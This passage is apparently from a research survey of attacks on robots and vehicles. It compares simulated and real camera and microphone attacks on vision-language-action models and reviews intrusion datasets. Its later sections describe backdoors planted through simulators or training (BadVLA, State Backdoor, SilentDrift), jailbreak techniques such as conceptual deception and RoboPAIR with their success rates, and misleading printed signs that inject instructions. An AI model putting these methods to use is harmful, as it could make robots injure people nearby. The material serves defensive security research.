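| Attack on pi0 | Task success in simulation | Task success on the real arm |
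|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| EM colour strip | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Light projection | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| EM truncation | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Laser colour strip | 76% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53% | 0 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues did not set a threshold for when an attack has worked, but a simple one is that it cuts the task success rate by more than half. By this rule, none of the six camera attacks worked on pi0 in simulation, but five worked on the real arm. Light projection stopped the real arm in nine of ten attempts, though a developer who had seen only the simulated results might have concluded that it was harmless.

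The other models show a similar pattern for cameras. The microphone results are very different.

| Model | Camera attacks that worked in simulation | Camera attacks that worked on the arm | Microphone attacks that worked in simulation | Microphone attacks that worked on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
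| pi0 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| pi0-fast | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Of the 24 combinations of camera attack and model, 23 worked on the arm, but only 6 of those had worked in simulation, a catch rate of 26 per cent. Precision was 100 per cent, but this means little because almost every combination worked on the arm. Six combinations picked at random would probably have achieved the same precision.

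For microphones, simulation correctly showed which of the eight combinations would work on the real arm. This result is more informative because only four of them did, and picking those four at random would have had a 1 in 70 chance of success. Without an instruction, OpenVLA-OFT also completed more attempts than pi0 in both settings. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 7 of 10 real attempts and an average of 62 per cent of simulated ones, while pi0 completed none of the real attempts and 18 per cent of the simulated ones.

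Microphone attacks may be easier to simulate than camera attacks because speech recognition turns the sound into text before the VLA receives it. An empty or altered instruction is much the same in a simulator as in a laboratory. A camera attack reaches the model as an image, and its effect depends on the lens, the lighting and everything else in view.

### How far the results support "strong alignment"

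Lu and colleagues write that the simulated and physical results are in "strong alignment" and that this validates the attack settings they found in simulation. The evidence supports a narrow version of this claim. Every combination that worked in simulation also worked on the arm, including the four microphone combinations. For pi0, the mildest camera attack was the same in both cases, and laser blinding was the most damaging in simulation and tied for most damaging on the arm.

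The results do not support using the simulation to decide that a robot is safe. Lu and colleagues write that pi0 and pi0-fast are substantially resilient to visual attacks, and suggest this is partly because the models use several camera views. That fits the simulated results, but on the real arm pi0-fast failed all 60 attempts under camera attack.

They also suggest that both models may have memorised the links between scenes, instructions and movements, which would let them finish a task without seeing clearly. This could explain much of the difference between the simulated and real results. A model might complete a familiar simulated task from memory, but miss a real block whose position changed between attempts. If so, the simulated tasks were too predictable to show how much the attacks had damaged the models' vision.

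The choice of threshold changes the figures but not the overall pattern. Two of the simulated results for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are within about one percentage point of the halfway threshold. If an attack counts as working when it removes at least a quarter of the model's normal success, 12 of the 24 camera combinations work in simulation and all 24 work on the arm, so the catch rate rises to 50 per cent. Simulated and real microphone results then agree in seven of eight combinations instead of all eight.

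Averaging the suites also hides some damage. On the suite of long tasks, three of the six strong attacks cut pi0's success by more than half. But the real task, moving one block, was short, and none of the six cut it that much on any of the other three suites.

If an arm fails all ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate extends up to about 31 per cent. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the laser colour strip may not have cut pi0's success rate by half. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between simulation and the real arm. Even for the EM colour strip, where the arm succeeded six times in ten, the interval ends at 88 per cent, below the simulated 93 per cent.

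The cause of the difference is much harder to identify, because both the tasks and the training changed. Lu and colleagues tuned the models for the real arm on one hour of demonstrations, which may have left those models less able to handle any unusual image.

The simulated and real attacks may also have differed in strength. In the simulator, strong laser blinding means an image that is 90 per cent laser pattern, but a real laser has no such setting. Even within the simulator, attacks labelled as stronger don't always do more damage. OpenVLA did better under the strong EM colour strip than under the medium one in two of the four suites, possibly because the strong version has more but narrower stripes.

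To separate these explanations, the team could add the simulated attacks to the live camera images of the real arm and compare the results with those of the physical attacks. The arm, task and model would be the same, so any difference would come from the attack itself. If the simulated attacks also stopped the arm, the existing images would be realistic enough, and the problem would be Libero or how the models were tuned.

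### Published traffic-sign attacks on commercial cars

Research on traffic signs provides the best evidence of false alarms, although it compares research models with commercial cars rather than a simulator with reality. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks that use printed patterns to stop a camera system from recognising a sign. Each had worked outdoors on models other than the one it was designed for.

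The team designed two versions of each attack, each with a different research model, and tested them on four cars from 2023 or 2024. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, so one could do both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, design model, car and sign. The team drove past each sign three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both of those combinations involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original researchers tried their attacks on unfamiliar models.

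The earlier results didn't show which attack was most dangerous to real cars. The attack with the highest published transfer rate (89.8 per cent) failed in all ten of its combinations, while the attack with the lowest (18.9 per cent) produced one of the two successes.

With only three drives per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as about 71 per cent. The overall result is much stronger, since the attacks failed in 84 of the 90 drives. The team had to rebuild all three attacks because the original code wasn't public. The rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better on research models, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures.

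### How a car's memory defeats a hidden sign

Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the attacks failed because the cars keep a sign in memory after recognising it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. These cars need to recognise a sign only once as they approach it, so an attack that hides the sign has to work for the whole approach.

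Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack fools it with probability $x$ each time. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m.$$

An attack that makes a car see a false sign benefits from the same memory, because it has to work only once:

$$P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the first probability is about 3 per cent and the second about 97 per cent. A study that scored each camera image separately would give both attacks a success rate of 50 per cent.

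Wang and colleagues used a more detailed version of the formula that lets the success rate vary with distance. They applied it to the three hiding attacks on six research models. The average success rate fell from 39.1 per cent to 12.6 per cent, much closer to the result on the cars.

Memory plausibly explains many of the failed attacks, but it doesn't explain the results for every car. The one car without this kind of memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the only car that any attack fooled did have it. The scoring may have had an effect similar to memory. A stop-sign attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so recognizing the sign briefly could have been enough.

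The formula also treats a car's chances to detect an object as independent, but a pattern that fools a camera at 20 m will often fool it at 18 m too. Multiplying the probabilities therefore likely understates how well hiding attacks work.

The team drove at 5 mph for safety, which would also have made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m before a sign at that speed, and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If the car tries to detect the sign once per second and the attack defeats 90 per cent of those attempts, the formula gives the attack a 24 per cent chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 5 mph and a 79 per cent chance at 30 mph. Some attacks that failed on the car park roof could therefore work on a road.

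A simulator would have the same problem if it tested the detection model without the rest of the car's software. The simulator's developer could easily add a memory for signs, but would first have to know that commercial cars have one. Manufacturers keep this software private, and Wang and colleagues discovered the memory only by experimenting on the cars.

### LiDAR attacks in recordings, simulators and laboratories

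Studies of LiDAR attacks often include a physical test, but it rarely produces a number that researchers could compare with a simulated result. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to standardise tests of objects that sit on a car's roof and are shaped to make a detector miss the car. They used three stages: edited KITTI recordings, the CARLA simulator, and a small physical test with a 3D-printed object on a small car.

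The printed object worked, and the team concludes that simulation can be an effective proxy for physical feasibility. But it reports the physical test as a demonstration, without a success rate. It left physical testing out of the formal protocol because such tests are complex and expensive and lack standard set-ups. The protocol therefore makes it easier to compare simulated results with each other, but not with the results of physical tests.

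Even the first two stages gave different results about what makes the attack work. The table shows how much of its accuracy each detector lost when the car carried a plain sphere or an object with an optimised shape.

| Detector | Sphere, KITTI | Optimised shape, KITTI | Sphere, CARLA | Optimised shape, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 30.7% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
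| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.2% | 47.0% | 46.0% |

In the KITTI recordings, the optimised shape harmed detection far more than the sphere did. In CARLA, it had almost no advantage over the sphere against three of the four detectors, so almost any object of that size might have worked as well. The team designed the shapes using KITTI, which may be why they had less of an advantage in CARLA. Testing both a plain sphere and the printed object on a real car would show whether the KITTI or the CARLA results are closer to reality.

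Simulated sensor noise had a large effect too. In one CARLA scenario, where another car cuts in front of the LiDAR-equipped car, the sphere lowered the detector's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.58 without added noise and from 0.73 to 0.41 with it. A researcher could therefore make the same object look harmless or dangerous by changing one setting, and only measurements from a real sensor can show which setting is right. Cheng and colleagues also set the brightness of every LiDAR point to zero to isolate the effect of shape, so their results leave out any effect of the object's material.

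*DisorientLiDAR* (2025), a study of attacks on LiDAR-based localisation, reports better agreement. Its attack had highly consistent effects on KITTI recordings (64-line LiDAR), in the Autoware driving software (128-line) and in a physical test (16-line). *DisorientLiDAR* still advises manufacturers not to rely on simulation alone. This is sensible, because correctly predicting one attack doesn't show how many others the simulations would miss.

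Some researchers compare the sensor data instead of the outcome. Bouferroum and colleagues did this for MirrorDrift, an attack that uses a moving mirror to disrupt a robot's localisation. Their simulated point cloud differed from a real one by a Chamfer distance of 0.028 m, a measure based on the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. This is good evidence that the simulated reflections are in the right place. But the simulation doesn't model the brightness of the points, so software that uses brightness could react differently to the simulated and real clouds.

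### Evidence on sim-to-real exploits

There is little evidence on sim-to-real exploits in either sense of the term. The main hardware evidence on tampered simulators comes from Rathbun and colleagues, who believe they are the first to show a hidden behaviour planted this way carrying over to real robots. Their tampered simulator occasionally shows the policy a trigger. If the policy doesn't respond with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator briefly replaces its actions with random ones, which usually lowers its score. The policy therefore learns to take the chosen action when the trigger appears, even though the attacker never sees or changes the score.

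The team tested this on two tasks with real counterparts: the wheeled robot's intersection and a Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table. When the trigger appeared, the policies took the attacker's action 92.3 and 93.2 per cent of the time. The results table lists these tasks as real-world environments, but the percentages come from simulation.

The physical evidence consists of photographs, videos and a graph of the wheeled robot's speed in two runs. When the trigger was present, the wheeled robot accelerated and hardly turned, while the Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. This is convincing evidence that the hidden behaviour can transfer from simulation to real robots, but not of how often it does, because the main paper gives no success rate for the real robots. The team had also built its simulated environments to be nearly identical to the real ones, which should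 have made transfer easier.

The best evidence on weaknesses that a policy acquires in training comes from research on robustness rather than security. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The policy's developers had trained it in simulation with random disturbances, and a team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in tunnels and caves.

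Shi and colleagues trained a second model to make the robot fall by changing its movement commands and adding small errors to its estimated orientation. When they limited the orientation errors to 2 degrees, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. With a limit of 3 degrees, the attack succeeded in both, although the team stopped the real robot before it hit the ground. Errors of almost 3 degrees also occurred naturally when the robot walked on a flat indoor floor.

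After further training against such attacks, the policy withstood new ones with errors of up to 5 degrees, again both in simulation and on the real robot. This agreement is impressive because it covers failed attacks as well as successful ones. But the experiment used only one robot, on flat ground. The attack also entered through the software, so the experiment tested whether the simulator reproduced the robot's movements, not whether it could simulate a physical attack on a sensor.

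Random testing would probably have missed weaknesses like this. In a simulated test of a simpler walking policy, none of four standard push tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while a trained attacker with the same maximum strength made it fall every time. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, and only three succeeded.

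Neither study demonstrates the purest kind of sim-to-real exploit, an attack that fails in the simulator but works on the robot because the attacker has found a difference between them. Rathbun and colleagues planted the weakness they exploited, and Shi and colleagues found theirs in the simulator. Nobody can find this kind of exploit by searching the simulator alone, because it would fail there. A team would have to measure where the simulator is inaccurate, for example in how slippery a surface is, and then try those conditions on a real robot.

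## Attacks on actuators and control commands recorded on testbeds

An attacker who can't deceive a robot's sensors may still be able to change its commands. The best-known recordings of such attacks come from small industrial plants and cars. Researchers made many of them on testbeds, which are real but isolated installations. These datasets contain only dozens of attacks, and the most popular one has serious faults. Their methods of comparing commands with movements can help protect robots, but the recorded signals mostly don't help with this.

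### Three places where an action can go wrong

Gong and colleagues distinguish the policy that chooses a robot's action, the software that turns the action into motor commands, the middleware that carries messages and the hardware that moves. An attacker can therefore corrupt the policy, the network that carries the action or the device that executes it. For example, an attack could make a joint turn 25 degrees instead of 10.

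| What the attacker corrupted | Model's output | Command at the motor | Measured movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10° | 10° | 10° |
| Model | 25° | 25° | 25° |
| Network | 10° | 25° | 25° |
| Device | 10° | 10° | 25° |

All three attacks produce the same measured movement, so a log of movements would show that the arm overshot but not why. Comparing the model's output with the movement reveals an attack on the network or the device, and the command at the motor shows which of the two it was. These comparisons can't detect a corrupted model, because the rest of the robot did exactly what the model commanded. Detecting one requires an independent way to judge whether 25 degrees made sense for the task.

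An attacker on the network might also falsify the measured movement. A camera watching the arm could help detect this if its images reach the detector by another route.

Ordinary failures can be just as hard to trace. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late.

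Liu, Guo and colleagues classify an attack by the first part of the system that the attacker corrupts. If hostile text makes a robot's planner order a dangerous movement, they don't count that as an attack on execution control. Without this rule, almost any attack that caused physical harm could count as an actuator attack, and the data on hijacked commands would look much more plentiful than it is.

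### Detecting a mismatch

A detector can predict the movement that a command should cause and measure the difference:

$$r_t = |y_t - \hat{y}_t|,$$

where $y_t$ is the measured movement at step $t$ and $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted one. Some difference is normal, because motors lag and sensors are noisy. One common method subtracts an allowance $b$ at each step and adds up what is left:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - b).$$

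The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 0.2 degrees and a threshold of 3 degrees, a steady error of 0.5 degrees per step would trigger the alarm at the eleventh step. An error of 0.1 degrees per step would never trigger it, although 200 such errors in the same direction would leave the joint 20 degrees off course. Comparing the joint's actual position with its commanded position would catch this drift.

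Developers can set a detector's allowance and threshold using recordings of normal operation, but they need recordings of attacks to measure how many it misses.

### Eleven days at a miniature water plant

iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built a small working water-treatment plant called SWaT. It treats about 19 litres a minute in six stages. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, describe 11 days of continuous recording that began in December 2015, with seven days of normal operation and four that included attacks. The recording has 946,722 samples, one per second, from 51 sensors and actuators, as well as network traffic.

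The team intercepted messages on the plant's network and changed sensor values before they reached the controllers. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, of which 26 targeted a single sensor or actuator, four targeted several points in one stage of the plant, and six extended over more than one stage. iTrust's dataset page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, gives the total as 41.

In one attack, the team made a tank's level appear to be 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded as if the tank were too full and ran a pump to move water out, while the real level fell below the low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps. The pump followed the controller's commands, so comparing those commands with the pump's actions would not have revealed the attack.

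The physical data has one column per device, so it doesn't give the reported and the true level side by side. A detector can estimate the true level from the flow of water:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \frac{(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{A},$$

where $h$ is the level, $q$ the flow in or out, $\Delta t$ the time between samples and $A$ the area of the tank's base. If the reported level jumps but the flows can't account for it, something is wrong with at least one reading.

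The labels come from the team's log of when each attack started and ended and which points it affected. The data is free, but iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets* requires users to request it, credit the centre, report their publications and let the centre publish their names. They may not share the data with anyone else.

### Problems with the SWaT data

*A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes SWaT as probably the most used dataset for testing attack detectors. Several researchers have since questioned results people obtain with it, and some of the problems are in its labels.

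*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found an attack whose start and end times matched no event on the published list. Another attack lasted 598 minutes, although Goh and colleagues describe attacks lasting from a few minutes to an hour. The other 34 events in that evaluation each lasted less than 30 minutes, so this attack makes up at least 37 per cent of the total attack time. A detector scored second by second could do well largely by finding that attack.

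Some labelled attacks may be impossible to find in the physical data. According to *Intrusion Detection in Binary Process Data* (2020), 18 of the 41 attacks had no observable influence on the process. The data may also contain unlabelled anomalies. The security company Kaspersky reports that its detector found seven that were unrelated to the attacks and unknown to the dataset's compilers. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is right, standard scoring counts some correct alarms as false.

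*SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2023) calls SWaT "nearly useless" for testing whether a detector can find a particular class of attack, because the dataset has few attacks and no repeats. If a detector catches the only example of an attack, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true detection rate for that attack runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

The attacks may also be too easy to detect. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) points out that the attackers usually didn't hide the changes they caused. Simple statistics can therefore detect the attacks very well. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compared a neural network with principal component analysis, a much older method that learns which readings normally rise and fall together. Principal component analysis scored 92.1 and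 the network scored 91.8. The score measures how reliably a detector ranks attacked moments above normal ones, and guessing scores about 50.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking. The neural network did better on F1, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, by 41.6 to 34.8. On a variant of F1 in the same comparison, random output scored 69.4, higher than either method.

*Position* (2024) criticises another common scoring rule, which credits a detector with catching an entire attack if it flags any moment of the attack. A detector that flags 1 per cent of seconds at random would have a 99.8 per cent chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack. The rule would then count all 600 seconds as correctly detected.

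*Position* concludes that researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark, citing another paper and a personal communication from the time-series researcher Eamonn Keogh. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) still calls the 2015 data challenging and realistic. It is reasonable to call the data realistic, since SWaT has real pumps, tanks and controllers, but hard to call it challenging when simple statistics match a neural network. The data is still useful for studying how a plant responds to an attack, but a small difference in score between two detectors is very weak evidence that one is better.

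iTrust has corrected and extended its data over the years. It released a version of the normal recording without the first 30 minutes, when the plant was emptying a tank. Two further releases, from July and December 2019, each have three hours of normal operation and one hour with six attacks. It also recorded security exercises in which participants attacked the plant, over three days in 2017 and four in 2019.

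For WaDi, a related water-distribution testbed, iTrust recorded 16 days of data, including 15 attacks, from 123 sensors and actuators. In 2019 it removed unstable readings and corrected the dates in the attack table. These changes help only if researchers say which data they used, and the 2021 survey found that almost no SWaT papers did this. Since July 2022, iTrust has not answered queries about its datasets.

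### A power-plant testbed with four versions

In South Korea, Shin, Lee and colleagues (*HAI security datasets*, 2023) connected a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment system through a power-generation simulator, so a disturbance in one can affect the others. They also automated the testbed to run many normal and hostile scenarios with little human effort.

| HAI version | Signals | Normal hours | Hours in attack files | Attacks |
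|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.07 | 59 | 177 | 123 | 38 |
| 21.03 | 78 | 352 | 112 | 50 |
| 22.04 | 86 | 279 | 100 | 58 |
| 23.05 | 86 | 249 | 79 | 52 |

The attack files also include normal operation before and after attacks. The versions list 198 attacks in total, but some may repeat the same scenarios. Each second of data has a label for whether an attack was under way. Earlier versions also label the affected process, while later ones identify the targeted controller and signal.

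The first entry in the table is a corrected version of a February 2020 release. Version 21.03 was meant to make the effects of attacks clearer, and 22.04 added subtler attacks. The team estimates from baseline scores in two competitions that attacks in 22.04 are about four times as hard to detect as those in 21.03. The estimate is rough, but it shows a team using detection results to improve its data.

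Version 23.05 comes with HAIEnd, a set of 225 signals from inside the boiler's control logic, recorded during the same experiments. HAIEnd is especially relevant to robots because researchers can use it to compare what the controller calculated with what the boiler did.

HAI's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and change the data if they give credit and share their version on the same terms. An outsider who found a wrong label could publish a corrected copy, which SWaT's terms forbid.

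A dataset of 50 or 60 attacks could include many that look alike, so more attacks don't necessarily mean more kinds of behaviour. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) compares SWaT, WaDi and HAI using five properties of how attacks unfold over time. Measuring variety this way could help a team decide what to record next.

### Hijacked messages in a real car

Data on car networks is closer to what a robot developer needs, because the messages control a moving machine. *A Comprehensive Guide to CAN IDS Data* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) released ROAD, a dataset recorded from the internal network of one mid-2010s car. It has 12 recordings of normal driving, totaling about three hours, and 33 attack recordings, totaling about 30 minutes. For safety, the attacks were carried out while someone drove the car on a dynamometer, which has rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in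 place.

ROAD has 33 attack recordings, of which 20 are originals and 13 are edited copies. In most of the originals, the team added a false message after each genuine message of the same type. This doubles the number of messages of that type, which a detector can notice. The edited copies leave out those genuine messages to imitate a masquerade attack, in which the attacker silences the real sender and takes its place.

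The team had already confirmed the physical effect of each original attack, which editing a recording would usually leave uncertain. Every message left in the edited copies had also passed through the car's network in that order. The copies are therefore better evidence than messages invented afterwards, though they are not recordings of true masquerade attacks.

Some attacks only changed the dashboard or the reversing lights. In others, the team sent four very different false wheel speeds, and the accelerator pedal stopped working. Four more recordings show the car after the team exploited a flaw, which it reported to the manufacturer and didn't publish. The car accelerated to a fixed speed and held it until the driver braked, regardless of the accelerator pedal. These recordings contain no false messages, so a detector has to compare the car's movement with the driver's input to find the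 mismatch.

ROAD's files are free to download. They include the time and content of the false messages, but the raw logs don't label each message. The team disguised the car's identity by renumbering message types, scrambling data fields and removing diagnostic messages. The new numbers don't preserve the messages' priority on the network, so researchers can't use the data to test a detector that relies on priority.

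| Dataset | Normal data | Attacks | Labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, 2015 | 7 days | 36 or 41, over four days | Each second | On request, no sharing |
| WaDi | 14 days | 15, over two days | Attack or no attack | On request, no sharing |
| HAI 23.05 | 249 hours | 52, in 79 hours of files | Each second | Open licence |
| ROAD | About 3 hours | 33 recordings, about 30 minutes | Time and content of false messages | Free download |

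Verma and colleagues also explain why such data is scarce. Anyone with common tools can add crude messages to a car's network, but a precise attack requires advanced hacking skill and knowledge of that model's secret message format. An experiment can endanger people or permanently disable a control unit, and few researchers have a dynamometer or test track. Manufacturers may also object to publication, and a team could need legal support as a result. Researchers face these obstacles with each new car, which helps to explain why ROAD covers only one.

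### Results that change from car to car

In *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tested five detectors on seven public car-network datasets, although no detector could run on all seven. They trained the detectors only on normal traffic. The table uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Best score | Score on ROAD | Worst score |
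|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNGram | 99.6 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| AssocRules | 97.9 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| MBA-OCSVM | 96.3 | 93.3 | 10.1 |
| CANet | 85.9 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| CANShield | 83.7 | 50.2 | 11.8 |

Each detector did well on the dataset its designers had used. FlowNGram, which learns the usual order of messages, was almost perfect on one car and close to useless on the ROAD dataset, while MBA-OCSVM did well on ROAD but poorly on that car. A developer who tested on only one dataset would have chosen the wrong detector for the other.

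Koltai and colleagues mostly used default settings, and better tuning might have raised some scores, although searching for better settings for CANet and CANShield brought only small improvements. Faults in the data could also explain some differences. The documented attack times are wrong for the only dataset on which two detectors scored zero. In the popular Car-Hacking dataset, the car was stationary during the attacks but moving in the normal recordings, so a detector could score well just by recognising a stationary car.

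### Recordings from drones, arms and ROS

Some public robot datasets contain part of what a defender would need. ALFA, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 47 flights by a real fixed-wing drone, with 23 engine failures and 24 faults in control surfaces such as the rudder. It includes 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault. The drone ran ROS, a common set of programs and message formats for robots. The logs include both commanded and measured values for quantities such as roll and airspeed.

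The voraus-AD dataset records about 2,100 runs of a robot arm doing a pick-and-place task, roughly 750 of them with deliberately caused faults such as collisions or added weight. ROSIDS23 records network traffic during attacks on a ROS system, including one in which an intruder sends its own messages to the robot's programs. It doesn't record joint movements, so it can help detect the intruder but not predict what the arm will do.

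ALFA and voraus-AD contain faults but no attacks. Fault data is still a better substitute for actuator attacks than for sensor spoofing, because a jammed rudder and a hijacked one can create the same mismatch between command and movement. But like sensor fault data, it doesn't show how an attacker would adapt, for example by keeping each error below the amount the alarm allows.

These datasets would be more useful combined. A team could send unauthorised commands to a robot arm through ROS while recording the network traffic, the command each motor received and how each joint moved. Liu, Guo and colleagues found few studies of attacks on middleware or execution control, so even a small recording of this kind would add something new.

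### Attacks that reach the motors through the model

An attacker can also make a learned model produce the harmful command. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, as Rathbun and colleagues did through a simulator. Liu, Guo and colleagues write that the trigger might be a phrase, an object, the robot's state or a block of movements. BadVLA is a method that plants a backdoor in a VLA. Gong and colleagues classify it as an attack on the model even though its effects appear in the robot's movements.

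State Backdoor, an attack from 2026, uses the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. The camera images and the instruction can look ordinary, so a dataset of suspicious pictures and prompts would not capture it. A useful dataset would have to include the joint positions before the first movement and, for comparison, runs from other starting positions.

SilentDrift, also from 2026, exploits how many VLAs choose a block of several movements at once. The arm may carry out the whole block before the model uses a new camera image, so small errors can add up. If a block has 16 movements and each is 1 mm off in the same direction, the gripper ends up 16 mm from where it should be. Recording only the first or last movement of each block would hide how the error grew.

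Bit-flip attacks alter individual bits of a trained model's stored weights. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Other flips change a weight only slightly, so a record should identify the changed weights and give the model's output before and after the attack.

All of these attacks belong in the "model" row of the first table, where the command and the movement agree. Checking the stored weights against a trusted copy could reveal a bit flip, but not a backdoor that was already in the trusted copy. Finding such a backdoor requires testing the model with many different inputs and states. Recordings from SWaT, HAI or ROAD are little help with this because their attackers didn't tamper with a learned model.

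### Using plant and vehicle data for robots

The recorded signals mostly don't carry over to robots. A detector trained on water levels and pumps has learned nothing about a robot arm's joints. Some robots use the same type of internal network as cars, but their messages mean different things. Koltai and colleagues' results show how much detector performance can vary even between cars.

Another obstacle is that SWaT and HAI have only one sample per second. Goh and colleagues justify this rate for SWaT by assuming that no significant attack on the plant could happen in less than a second. That may be true of a water tank, but a robot arm moving at 1 m per second could hit someone between two samples. The Franka arm that Lu and colleagues attacked can take 1,000 commands per second, so its logs would need many more samples per second.

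Comparing commands with movement should also work on robots if the prediction of movement suits the robot. Movement is harder to predict for an arm than for a pump, because an arm often touches things. An arm pushing a heavy box may move less than its command specifies even though nothing is wrong. The detector would need to account for loads and contact to avoid false alarms during ordinary work.

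Robot developers can also borrow recording and testing methods from these datasets. Automated scenarios like HAI's would make it easier to record many repetitions of an attack, which SWaT lacks. ROAD's team checked that each attack physically affected the car, so a label means that the attack had a physical effect, not only that someone sent a message. Developers should record network traffic and physical measurements in the same log, because an attack may be visible in only one of them.

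Because recorded attacks are scarce, many attack detectors for plants and vehicles learn only from normal data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that attack labels are often limited or costly to obtain, while normal operation is usually easier to record. A robot maker could train a detector on its existing logs of normal operation and save its few recorded attacks for testing.

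## Attack sets for robots controlled by vision and language models

Attack sets from 2025 and 2026 use hostile instructions, printed text, altered images and poisoned training data to test learned models that read instructions. The recordings from plants and cars include no such models. Most of the attack sets' results concern which requests a model accepts, what plans it produces, or how it moves in simulation. Two of the teams below also ran attacks on robot arms, but their papers report no measurements of force or damage.

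### Hostile instructions

Yeke and colleagues based RoboJailBench on 18 categories of harm. A language model extracted candidate categories from safety standards for industrial robots. Experts then merged these and added others from accident reports and earlier research. The list includes physical dangers, such as crushing someone or gripping too hard, as well as theft, trespassing and secretly recording people.

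One image, for example, pairs the hostile goal of smashing a water bottle against a counter with the harmless goal of putting it in an open drawer. Such pairs stop a model from scoring well by refusing everything. The benchmark's overall score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2SU}{S+U},$$

where $S$ is the share of attacks that fail and $U$ is the share of harmless goals that the model accepts. A model that refuses everything has $S=1$ and $U=0$, so it scores 0.

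The benchmark has 590 images, made up of the 90 generated ones (five for each category) and 100 from each of the five existing datasets. The main target was Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The table gives the success rates of the two strongest attacks when the model had no added defence. An attack succeeded if the model answered "okay" to a hostile goal instead of "deny".

| Source of images | Conceptual deception | RoboPAIR |
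|---|---|---|
| DROID | 37% | 17% |
| RoboVQA | 96% | 78% |
| RH20T | 99% | 69% |
| Robo2VLM | 29% | 25% |
| NVIDIA driving data | 98% | 70% |
| Generated images | 94% | 81% |

Conceptual deception describes a harmful act in words that hide the harm, while RoboPAIR searches automatically for wording that works. The DROID and RH20T image sets both show robot arms at work, but conceptual deception succeeded on 37 per cent of one and 99 per cent of the other. With 100 images in each set, chance can't explain a difference this large. It may come from the hostile goals, which a language model wrote separately for each image and may have made more obviously harmful in some sets. The success rates therefore don't show that one robot's surroundings are safer than another's.

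Nobody operated a robot for these tests. A model that answers "okay" might still fail to plan the harmful movement, or the arm might fail to carry it out. RH20T's original recordings include force, sound and the arm's actions, but RoboJailBench uses only one image from each scene it adapts.

RoboGuard, one of the two defences in the benchmark, translates an instruction into a plan before checking it. Yeke and colleagues found that the translation sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently". A plan to pour boiling water can therefore look the same as a plan to pour water, although the physical consequences are very different.

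### Printed text in the scene

An attacker who can't give a robot instructions directly may be able to leave text where its camera will see it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs and searched automatically for effective wording. It tested the signs on systems for emergency drone landing, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. CHAI consistently outperformed earlier attacks. The test on a real vehicle is useful because the camera has to read the sign under real lighting and from wherever the vehicle is.

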